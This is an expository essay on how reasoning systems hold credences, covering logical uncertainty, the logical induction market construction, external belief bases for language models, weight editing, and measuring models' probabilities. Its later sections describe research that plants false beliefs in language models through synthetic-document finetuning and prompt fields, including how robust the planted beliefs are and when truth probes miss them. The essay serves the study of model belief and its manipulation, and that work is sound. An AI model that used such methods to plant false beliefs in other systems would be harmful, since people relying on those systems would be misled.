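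A credence is a state of the system and need not be a sentence about a number. A robot might keep the value 0.15 in a memory cell linked to a proposition P, and its planner might multiply by that value whenever it compares actions. The robot has a credence of 0.15 in P because of how the value affects what it does. It need not be able to represent the statement "P is 15% likely", let alone use it as a premise. The same is true of beliefs stored as sentences. A robot that stores "The key is in the drawer" believes that the key is there, without first having to believe that its memory contains this sentence.

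Some systems have credences about probabilities, and Cheeseman explained when these are useful. Suppose a black box produces decimal digits, and we want to know how likely the next one is to be a 7. Before seeing any digits, the natural answer is 0.1. After 10,000 digits in no noticeable order, with each digit appearing 1,000 times, the answer is still 0.1, but we expect further digits to move it much less. The standard deviation, a measure of our uncertainty about the probability, has shrunk to about 0.003. This matters to an agent that is deciding whether to collect more evidence. An agent that has to bet on the next digit immediately will make the same decision with the single number 0.1, so it doesn't need credences about probabilities.

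Hadley pointed out that using probabilities does not remove the problem of equivalent sentences. A robot that stores a separate number for each sentence could have a credence of 0.7 in "p or q" and 0.6 in "q or p". These credences violate the laws of probability, which the robot will obey only if its builder finds a way to make it recognize that the sentences are equivalent.

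## Confidence in what has not yet been proved: logical induction

The laws of probability require much more of a robot than giving "p or q" and "q or p" the same credence. They again require logical omniscience, this time in the robot's credences. For example, a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain that 8,191 is prime, because the axioms imply it, even if the agent has never checked.

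The betting argument for coherence has the same flaw. Suppose the agent sells, for 0.70, a bet that pays 1 if 8,191 is prime. A bookmaker who has done the 24 divisions can buy it and be sure to gain 0.30, but losing such a bet looks more like ignorance than irrationality. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) cites the philosopher Ellery Eells's 1990 objection that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks.

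Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic or arithmetic already settles but that the agent has not yet worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input was determined by a coin toss we did not see, and thinking longer will not help. We may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we have not done the calculation. This second kind of uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it by thinking longer, without any new observation.

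### Reasonable credences for 8,191

Near a large number N, roughly one in ln N whole numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 8,191 this fraction is 1/9.01, so someone who knows only the number's size could sensibly have a credence of about 0.11 that it is prime. Half of all whole numbers are even, and no prime above 2 is even, so learning that 8,191 is odd doubles the credence. Ruling out 3 as a divisor multiplies it by 3/2, ruling out 5 by 5/4, and ruling out any prime p by p/(p − 1).

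| Primes ruled out as divisors | Credence that 8,191 is prime |
|---|---|
| none | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.49 |
| the first ten, up to 29 | 0.70 |
| all 24, up to 89 | 1 |

The last figure comes from the argument that a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The multiplication would give about 0.91, because it treats the divisions as independent. The table is a rule-of-thumb illustration, and none of the algorithms described below produced it.

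The prover with a limit of ten divisions had no belief about whether 8,191 is prime, but these credences reflect its partial work. They would also have been useful to o3-mini. By the same method, ruling out only the first ten primes as divisors of 6,340,427 gives a credence of about 0.40 that the number is prime, which is too low to call it prime.

A coherent agent could not carry out this calculation, even though it looks like an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. The agent would already be certain that 2 does not divide 8,191, so it would learn nothing from the first division.

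### Hacking and Gaifman relax the laws

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. The agent needs to give a logical truth a credence of 1 only if it knows that the sentence is true. It needs to add its credences in A and B to get its credence in "A or B" only if it knows that A and B cannot both be true. An agent can know some premises without knowing what follows from them, so it may have a credence of 0.11 that 8,191 is prime if it has not checked for divisors. Once it concludes that the number is prime, its credence must be 1.

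Haim Gaifman's "Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements" (2004) applies the laws of probability only to a limited collection of sentences that the agent is considering, and counts only the implications that the agent can establish with its limited means. If the collection contains "8,191 is prime" and "7 divides 8,191", and the agent can see that these exclude each other, its credences in them must not add up to more than 1. A long proof that passes through sentences outside the collection does not constrain the agent's credences.

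Both proposals permit logical uncertainty but provide little guidance on how uncertain to be. Before anyone tries dividing 8,191, Hacking's rule allows a credence of 0.11 that it is prime, but also a credence of 0.999. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the laws until somebody has proved an implication does not determine what the credences should be before the proof.

### A market in sentences

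Logical induction treats credences as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents for "8,191 is prime" on day n therefore represents a credence of 0.7, written Pₙ("8,191 is prime") = 0.7.

Besides the prices, the definition has three parts.

1. A *deductive process* publishes theorems, a finite number each day, and never withdraws any. In the main example, it has by day n published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Its list on day n is thus what a prover with a limit of n characters believes.
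2. A *trader* is a program that places orders to buy and sell shares each day in response to the prices so far. It must work out its strategy in polynomial time, which means within some fixed power of n. A trader allowed n³ steps has 1,000 on day 10 and 1,000,000 on day 100.
3. A *plausible world* on day n makes each sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems published so far true. It may still contain contradictions that nobody has yet uncovered. Each plausible world gives a value to a trader's cash and shares.

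A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings in plausible worlds have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so a market with this price is not a logical inductor.

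A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, and the trader buys ten of each for $5. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ can be proved. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A logical inductor may lose 30 cents to a bookmaker who has already done the 24 divisions, but no strategy that a fast program can carry out at limited risk can win unlimited money from it.

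### Setting prices against every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market of this kind exists for every deductive process, and gave an algorithm for it. The construction is difficult because there are infinitely many traders and each reacts to the prices.

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. No program can reliably pick them out from other programs, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time allowance. It stops a program that exceeds its allowance and treats it as placing no order. On day n, only the first n pairs take part.
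2. Give each trader a budget, and shrink its orders so that it cannot lose more than the budget in any plausible world. Because nobody knows in advance how much a good strategy must risk, the algorithm runs copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
3. Add up all their orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2 to the power of −(k + b). The result behaves as one large trader. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader would exploit it too.
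4. Find prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

An example with one sentence and two traders illustrates the last step. One trader orders 2 × (0.7 − price) shares and the other orders 0.4 − price, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so their orders cancel. This price is an average of their estimates, 0.7 and 0.4, weighted by how much each trades for a given gap between its estimate and the price. A trader that loses its budget stops influencing prices.

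With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that balancing prices exist, provided that the large trader's orders vary continuously with prices. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of each sentence the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Some set of prices stays unchanged under this rule. At those prices, the large trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only those that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through sets of prices until it finds one close enough to balancing that the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains never total more than $1, so neither the large trader nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

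### Learning ahead of the proofs

The main theorems all follow from the criterion by the same kind of argument. If the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could use the defect to make unlimited money.

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem approaches 1, the price of every contradiction approaches 0, and the limiting prices of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve by itself. A program can handle theorems by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when it finds a proof, and an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski was fully coherent in the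 limit.

Another theorem concerns sentences whose proofs are still out of reach. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "On input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but that may take far longer than n days. For large enough n, a logical inductor still gives the nth sentence a high credence by day n. Otherwise a trader could buy each underpriced sentence, wait for the proof, collect its dollar and buy another.

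Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking formulas without proofs. In their telling, Hardy verified enough of the formulas to start trusting new ones. He was generalizing from cases, which is induction in the everyday sense. A logical inductor with a belief threshold of 0.99 would therefore eventually believe each new sentence in the sequence long before a prover with the same deadline could.

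The inductor learns relationships between sentences in the same way. It may be unable to predict whether the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but by day n its credences in the three answers come to add up to approximately 1. Where it finds no pattern, it uses frequencies. If no efficient method predicts certain very distant digits of π, its credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1.

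### Trusting its own judgment

A logical inductor also has credences about its own credences, since arithmetic can describe the algorithm that computes them. It learns to give high credence to true statements about its credences and low credence to false ones, provided a fast program can write the statements down. One such statement is "the credence in φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". The inductor can still err about this statement when its credence in φₙ is very close to 0.6 or 0.7.

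Requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with the price avoids a paradox. Let χₙ be the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth $1, so traders should buy. If it is 90 cents, the sentence is false, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would balance the market. With continuous orders, a balancing price exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

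By Löb's theorem, a consistent prover of the usual kind cannot prove, for every φ, that φ is true if it can prove φ. A logical inductor can have a probabilistic version of this trust. Roughly:

Pₙₒw(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, its present credence in φ on that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it now considers φ unlikely. Like the other results, this one applies to sequences of sentences, with an error that shrinks along the sequence. The threshold is also blurred, so a later credence just above 95% counts only partly as exceeding it.

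The blurring matters for sentences like the one in the proof of Löb's theorem. When φ in that proof is a contradiction, the self-referential sentence is in effect "The system cannot prove this sentence". Its counterpart in the market is χₙ, which states that its own later price will be below 50 cents. Given that the price will be exactly 50 cents, χₙ is false and the inductor gives it a credence near 0, but given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives it a credence of about 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later judgment in general without trusting it about a sentence designed to make that judgment wrong.

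The inductor similarly learns to trust the axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes confident by day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. It learns this from experience, without the long proof that a prover would need.

A logical inductor never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that statement. Its credence settles strictly between 0 and 1. No computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can approach certainty about every true claim of the form "every number has this property" as it checks more numbers, although some mathematicians would like one that does.

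### No promises about any particular day

These theorems concern what happens as the days go on forever. The inductor's credence in the nth sentence is guaranteed to be accurate by day n only for n above some number, and the criterion puts no limit on how large that number is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give every sentence a credence of 0 on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2", and still meet the criterion.

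The criterion therefore doesn't determine what credence a reasoner should have today that 8,191 is prime. The credence must approach 1, but before that it could be 0.11, 0.999 or 0. Credences can also be badly incoherent for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that on day 17 has a credence of 0.12 in "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 in ψ. Dividing the first by the second, as the definition of conditional probability requires, makes φ 1,200% likely given ψ. Their algorithm lists credences for only finitely many sentences each day and gives every other sentence 0, so a sentence and its negation can both start at 0.

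For the same reason, no experiment could show that a trained neural network is a logical inductor. Researchers can record only finitely many of its credences, and any finite record could be the start of either a logical inductor or a market that any competent trader would exploit forever. They can test for a particular property, such as whether the network's credences in exclusive answers add up to 1. But a logical inductor may lack that property on any given day, so neither passing nor failing the test would show whether the network meets the criterion.

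Different logical inductors can also disagree about an unproved statement for a long time. MacFie (2017) models fair bets on such statements in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, and sees a similar subjectivity in the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a result as very probable instead of certain. Two competent mathematicians could assign the same statement different probabilities based on the same incomplete evidence.

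Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It simulates a growing number of traders and finds the prices by brute-force search. It also has no way to prioritize questions, so a robot that urgently needs to know whether a particular number is prime cannot direct computation to that question. Doyle's complaint about logics of belief applies here too, since the algorithm has no means of weighing the value of an answer against the computation needed to find it.

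### Adding choices

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed the missing connection with action in "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and learns the reward for each option it chooses. Hypotheses replace traders. They are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for taking it. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may dismiss it only if the rewards fall short of the promises. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards in the long run.

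Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between 5 cents and a bet that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is a 7. If it cannot predict the digits, it learns to value the bet at about 10 cents and to take it. To do this, it only has to estimate the reward from its choices, not assign a credence to every sentence of arithmetic. The theory also covers games between agents of this kind, where each player's reward depends on what the others have learned.

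These guarantees also concern the long run. An agent that satisfies them may first make any finite number of bad choices, so they are little help to a robot that has to decide once, in limited time, whether to rely on 8,191 being prime.

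## Facts planted in a language model, and what it infers from them

The stored-sentence and time-limited definitions both start from a belief base, which a language model does not have, so some researchers have built one alongside a model. Others change one fact inside a model and observe what else changes, which tests whether anything in it behaves like a stored belief.

### A belief base outside the model

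*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) quotes a question-answering system that described oxygen as colorless and then as blue. The system then answered that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. It is hard to tell from these answers what the system believed about oxygen.

To fix this, Kassner and colleagues kept a model's answers in an external memory and revised them there. The model, Macaw, answered yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants and gave a confidence for each answer. The memory stored each sentence as true or false, with the confidence as its weight. The researchers also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "If X is a dog, X has a tail", with a penalty for breaking each one. Changing one of Macaw's answers also carried a penalty, which depended on Macaw's confidence in that answer. A program called a constraint solver then looked for the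 set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

According to Macaw's answers, for example, a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose these answers have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and the penalties are 0.8 for breaking the rule that trees are plants and 1 for breaking the rule that no plant is a vertebrate.

| Change to Macaw's answers | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| a pine is not a vertebrate | 0.7 |
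| a pine is not a plant | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |

The solver gives up the claim that a pine is a vertebrate, much as belief-base revision gives up the sentences an agent values least.

The system also added Macaw's earlier answers to later questions. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that is high only if a system accepts most true sentences and few false ones.

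| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| with relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| with the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| with both | 86.6 | about 96% |

The gain in accuracy partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They labeled some sentences by hand and inferred the other labels using the same rules that the solver enforces, so enforcing the rules moves answers towards the labels. The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several other accepted sentences, such as "rats catch mice", each counted slightly in favor of rats being cats.

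The entries in the memory are beliefs in the stored-sentence sense, since anyone can read them and the system answers from them. But they are beliefs of the whole system, not of Macaw alone, which did not change and on its own accepted sentences as strange as "A poodle is a bathroom". People also had to write the rules, although Kassner and colleagues suggested that a later version could get them by querying the model.

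Without such a solver, models revise their beliefs less reliably. *AGM-Bench*, a test based on the AGM theory of belief revision, gave seven models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they also changed beliefs that the new information did not affect. After several revisions, they kept relying on information that the test had withdrawn. Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

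### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Weight editing tries to change what a model holds true without any external memory. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how one method, AlphaEdit, could make a model answer that the capital of France is Rome. AlphaEdit records the model's internal activity at the last token of "France", treats part of the weights as a store that links such patterns to content, and adjusts those weights so that the pattern for "France" leads to "Rome".

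If a language model is edited to answer that Rome is the capital of France, it should also answer that the Eiffel Tower, which is still in Paris, is not in the capital. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. An edited model may give the new answer to one question and the old answers to related ones. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, as the title of *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) indicates. Konolige's robot does not have this problem, because changing a sentence in its base automatically changes everything the robot derives from that sentence.

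But we can call this a failure only if we know what the model should have concluded. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that there is often no clear answer. Suppose someone edits a model to accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and the edit does not determine how likely the model should consider each. If the edit is that the Moon is made of cheese, nobody can list the consequences, which might include that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

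The right response also depends on what else the model believes. In the earlier steel subsidy example, Abe and Bob learned the same thing but drew opposite conclusions because they had stored different sentences. Nobody can look up whether a language model resembles Abe or Bob. Hase and colleagues add that an edit usually comes without a source or supporting evidence, which a person would consider before accepting a surprising claim. They also ask, much as Doyle did for earlier systems, how much computation a model should use to keep its beliefs coherent rather than to pursue its goals.

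To get a clear standard for judging edits, they built a small artificial case. They generated noisy sentences from a database of facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They used the Bayesian model to calculate exactly how each new fact should change the probabilities of related ones. After editing, the language model's probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones. This standard was available only because the researchers had generated the training text, and nobody has one for a model trained on much of the internet.

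### Planting a fact with 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning plants a false claim in a language model by training it further. Researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. This description can settle some of the questions that Hase and colleagues raised. For instance, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year still has the same length. A language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers train the target model on them.

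Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims in this way, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with publicly available weights. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web texts. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For the prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective one. The claims fell into four groups.

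| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

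To measure generality, the researchers tested whether the model used a claim when the question didn't mention it. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last. Document training and prompting both affected such answers for most claims, while AlphaEdit largely failed. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones.

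The documents were all in English, but the trained models gave answers that fitted the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. So if these models have beliefs, those beliefs are not tied to the English sentences the way they would be in a robot that stores sentences without translating them.

To measure robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against each claim over four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often abandoned the claim. The trained models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Blatant falsehoods were the least stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that asserted it.

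The third measure was internal similarity. Ordinary truth probes classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, but they did the same for claims supplied in a prompt, even though the model often abandoned those when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, planting 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and training probes to tell true from false, including among the planted claims. These probes detected every subtle and blatant falsehood planted by document training, but none of the false events dated after the training data ended and only two of the five dated before. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes detected, since the probes may have used quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

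The success with events after the training data ended is also less impressive than it looks, because the original model often already agreed with the false version. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that they had not happened. In general, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted how well a claim took hold, and accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

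Warnings made little difference. When every document began by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the blatantly false claims were planted less successfully. Replacing respected institutions with invented ones had no clear effect either. The models apparently accepted the documents without taking their trustworthiness into account. However, training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claim was true did not plant it.

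### Doubts about what was planted

Some experiments with such documents have found narrower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not their behavior on practical tasks. The subjects may explain part of the difference, since an attitude to factory farming does not affect a task as directly as an oven temperature affects a recipe.

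Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether a language model has adopted a planted belief is about as hard as checking whether it holds any other belief. The model might be playing a role, or might believe the claim only in some contexts, as with the inverse cube law. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* goes further and describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. If that is right, generality and robustness are separate tendencies, and a model can have one without the other.

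### A stored sentence in the prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came closer to giving a language model a belief base. They trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, rather than a new model for each claim, and put the relevant claim in a labeled field before each document. They then put new claims in that field and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. In one test, the claim in the field was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user asked for help with a travel guide to the Canadian capital.

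The original model often went along with such claims but almost always mentioned where they came from. Someone who says "according to your note, the capital is in the mountains" is using the claim as a premise but doesn't necessarily believe it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted a response only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

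The field works much like an entry in a belief base. A person can read, replace or delete it, and the model uses its contents as a premise in unrelated tasks. But the rest of what the model takes to be true is still in its weights, where it can conflict with the field. When users insisted that a claim was wrong, the model gave it up more readily than models trained on documents about that single claim.

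A further difficulty is that, in one version of the experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model directly for using a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. They acknowledge that this might teach the model to keep quiet without changing what it believes, so they also translated its internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". A false claim in the field produced many such terms in the original model, but in the trained models it produced no more than a true claim did. This is some evidence that the trained models were not privately rejecting the claim, though the absence of those words does not show that they believed it.

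### Written reasoning as a proof budget

We could apply the time-limited definition to a language model by limiting the number of tokens it may write before it answers. The model would then believe, at a given limit, whatever it concludes after that much reasoning.

Even one written premise can change a model's conclusion, as Macaw's answers about the swallow show. Macaw could already answer that a swallow is not a fish, but it used this fact to answer a question about gills only when the sentence was in its input. A reasoning model can write such a premise itself.

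Slocum and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would lead a model to reject a planted claim. They trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six false claims and told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing it to write an exact number of tokens. None of these consistently weakened the planted beliefs. For the claim about baking cakes, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still decided on 450°F.

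Slocum and colleagues stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself. That is roughly 900 words, far shorter than the long computer-checked proofs that agents built on language models have written. They also suggest that developers had not trained models to question their own beliefs, so newer models may behave differently. Whether more reasoning helps also depends on the question. A model can work out by division whether 8,191 is prime, but if it misremembers the usual temperature for baking a cake, it can't correct the mistake by thinking longer.

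A prover with sound rules and true premises never reaches a false conclusion, and a larger budget can only add to what it proves. Neither is true of a language model. It can write down an invalid step, as o3-mini did when it concluded from a few quick checks that 6,340,427 was prime. Extra reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a false one. Slocum and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B switched between the truth and the planted claim in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the claim was blatantly false, but towards the claim if it was more plausible.

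The outcome is also partly random. A prover that searches in a fixed order gets the same result every time, but a language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two attempts with the same limit can reach different conclusions. Qwen3-32B rarely changed sides, so its conclusion depended heavily on where its reasoning happened to start. There may therefore be no single conclusion that the model reaches within 1,000 tokens.

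Finally, nobody can list the premises a language model reasons from. In a formal proof, each line is either a premise from the base or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a checker can tell which. A language model can introduce a new premise at any point, and a reader cannot always tell whether the model learned it in training or made it up. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When they asked the model to improve a trading program, it cited 2018 research by Dr. Elena Marconi, a fictional researcher from the planted description. Sutradhar and Roger's model invented its own authorities to support a claim in its prompt.

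## Whether a language model's probabilities obey the laws of probability

Experiments with planted facts mostly classify a model as accepting a claim or rejecting it. Researchers who attribute credences to language models get the number in one of three ways, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish:

1. The token probability is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token after a question about the claim.
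2. The stated probability is the figure that the model writes when someone asks how confident it is.
3. The sampling frequency is the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives a particular answer.

These can differ widely. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,191 is prime, and it gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
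| Correct | 0.10 |
| No | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.15 |
| Let | 0.10 |

The model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.50. If someone asks how confident it is, it might write "90%". If it can reason before answering, it might do the 24 divisions and answer yes in 20 out of 20 attempts, a frequency of 1.

The 0.50 probability of "Yes" depends on how the model words its answer as well as on how confident it is. "Correct" also affirms the claim, and "Let" is probably the start of "Let me check". If further training made the model more likely to begin with "Correct", the probability of "Yes" could fall to 0.45 while the model remained just as confident in the claim.

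The sampling frequency depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how predictable a model's choice of tokens is. A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" at a temperature of 1 will answer yes about 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's credences. A person who is 70% sure that a number is prime, and has to answer yes or no, will say yes every time. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish randomness in producing an answer from uncertainty about the world, and note that researchers usually assume the two coincide.

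### Strength of belief as assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, derive credences from token probabilities in a way that removes some of the influence of wording. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all answers that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". They do the same for answers that dissent. Then:

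credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

In the example, assent has 0.60 and dissent has 0.15, so the credence is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

Keeling and Street reject this kind of formula because it discards "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "Probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such answers out because they think a model should write "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and nobody could check this independently if those words helped to determine the credence. Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to answer. A model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and choosing one wording as the true measure seems arbitrary.

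The formula cannot detect lies either, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. If a model were trained to claim that the sky is green, the formula would assign it a high credence in that claim even if the training had changed only its answers.

Whether a model's credences ought to be coherent depends, in their view, on how developers trained it. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states serve their purpose when they help it predict text, whether or not the text is true. If that text often affirms p and often denies it, credences above 0.5 in both p and "not p" may help the model predict it. Those credences would not make the model irrational. Training that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states the second purpose of representing what is true, and then the accuracy argument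 for coherence applies to the model as it does to people. Selecting the training text for its truth might have the same effect.

As Hofweber and colleagues mention, one difficulty is that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an incoherent model with both kinds of training may be falling short of the standard of truth, or it may be accurately reflecting contradictory text.

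### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street think that researchers who talk about a model's confidence generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for something less puzzling, such as a useful warning signal. Many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model could produce good probabilities by imitating a careful person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own, which those probabilities might misrepresent.

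Researchers can mean these claims literally and still be wrong. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences, which might explain abilities such as navigating a simulated space from written descriptions. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Even if models do have credences, the three methods may all fail to measure them reliably, in which case researchers' published attributions could be generally false.

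### Tests of the static laws

If one of the three numbers measures a rational model's credence, it should obey the laws of probability. In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) questioned GPT-4 and three other models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England (*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*). They combined the answers into sums that must equal 0 if the credences are coherent, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The models' sums deviated from 0 in much the same pattern as people's do, and larger models' sums deviated less.

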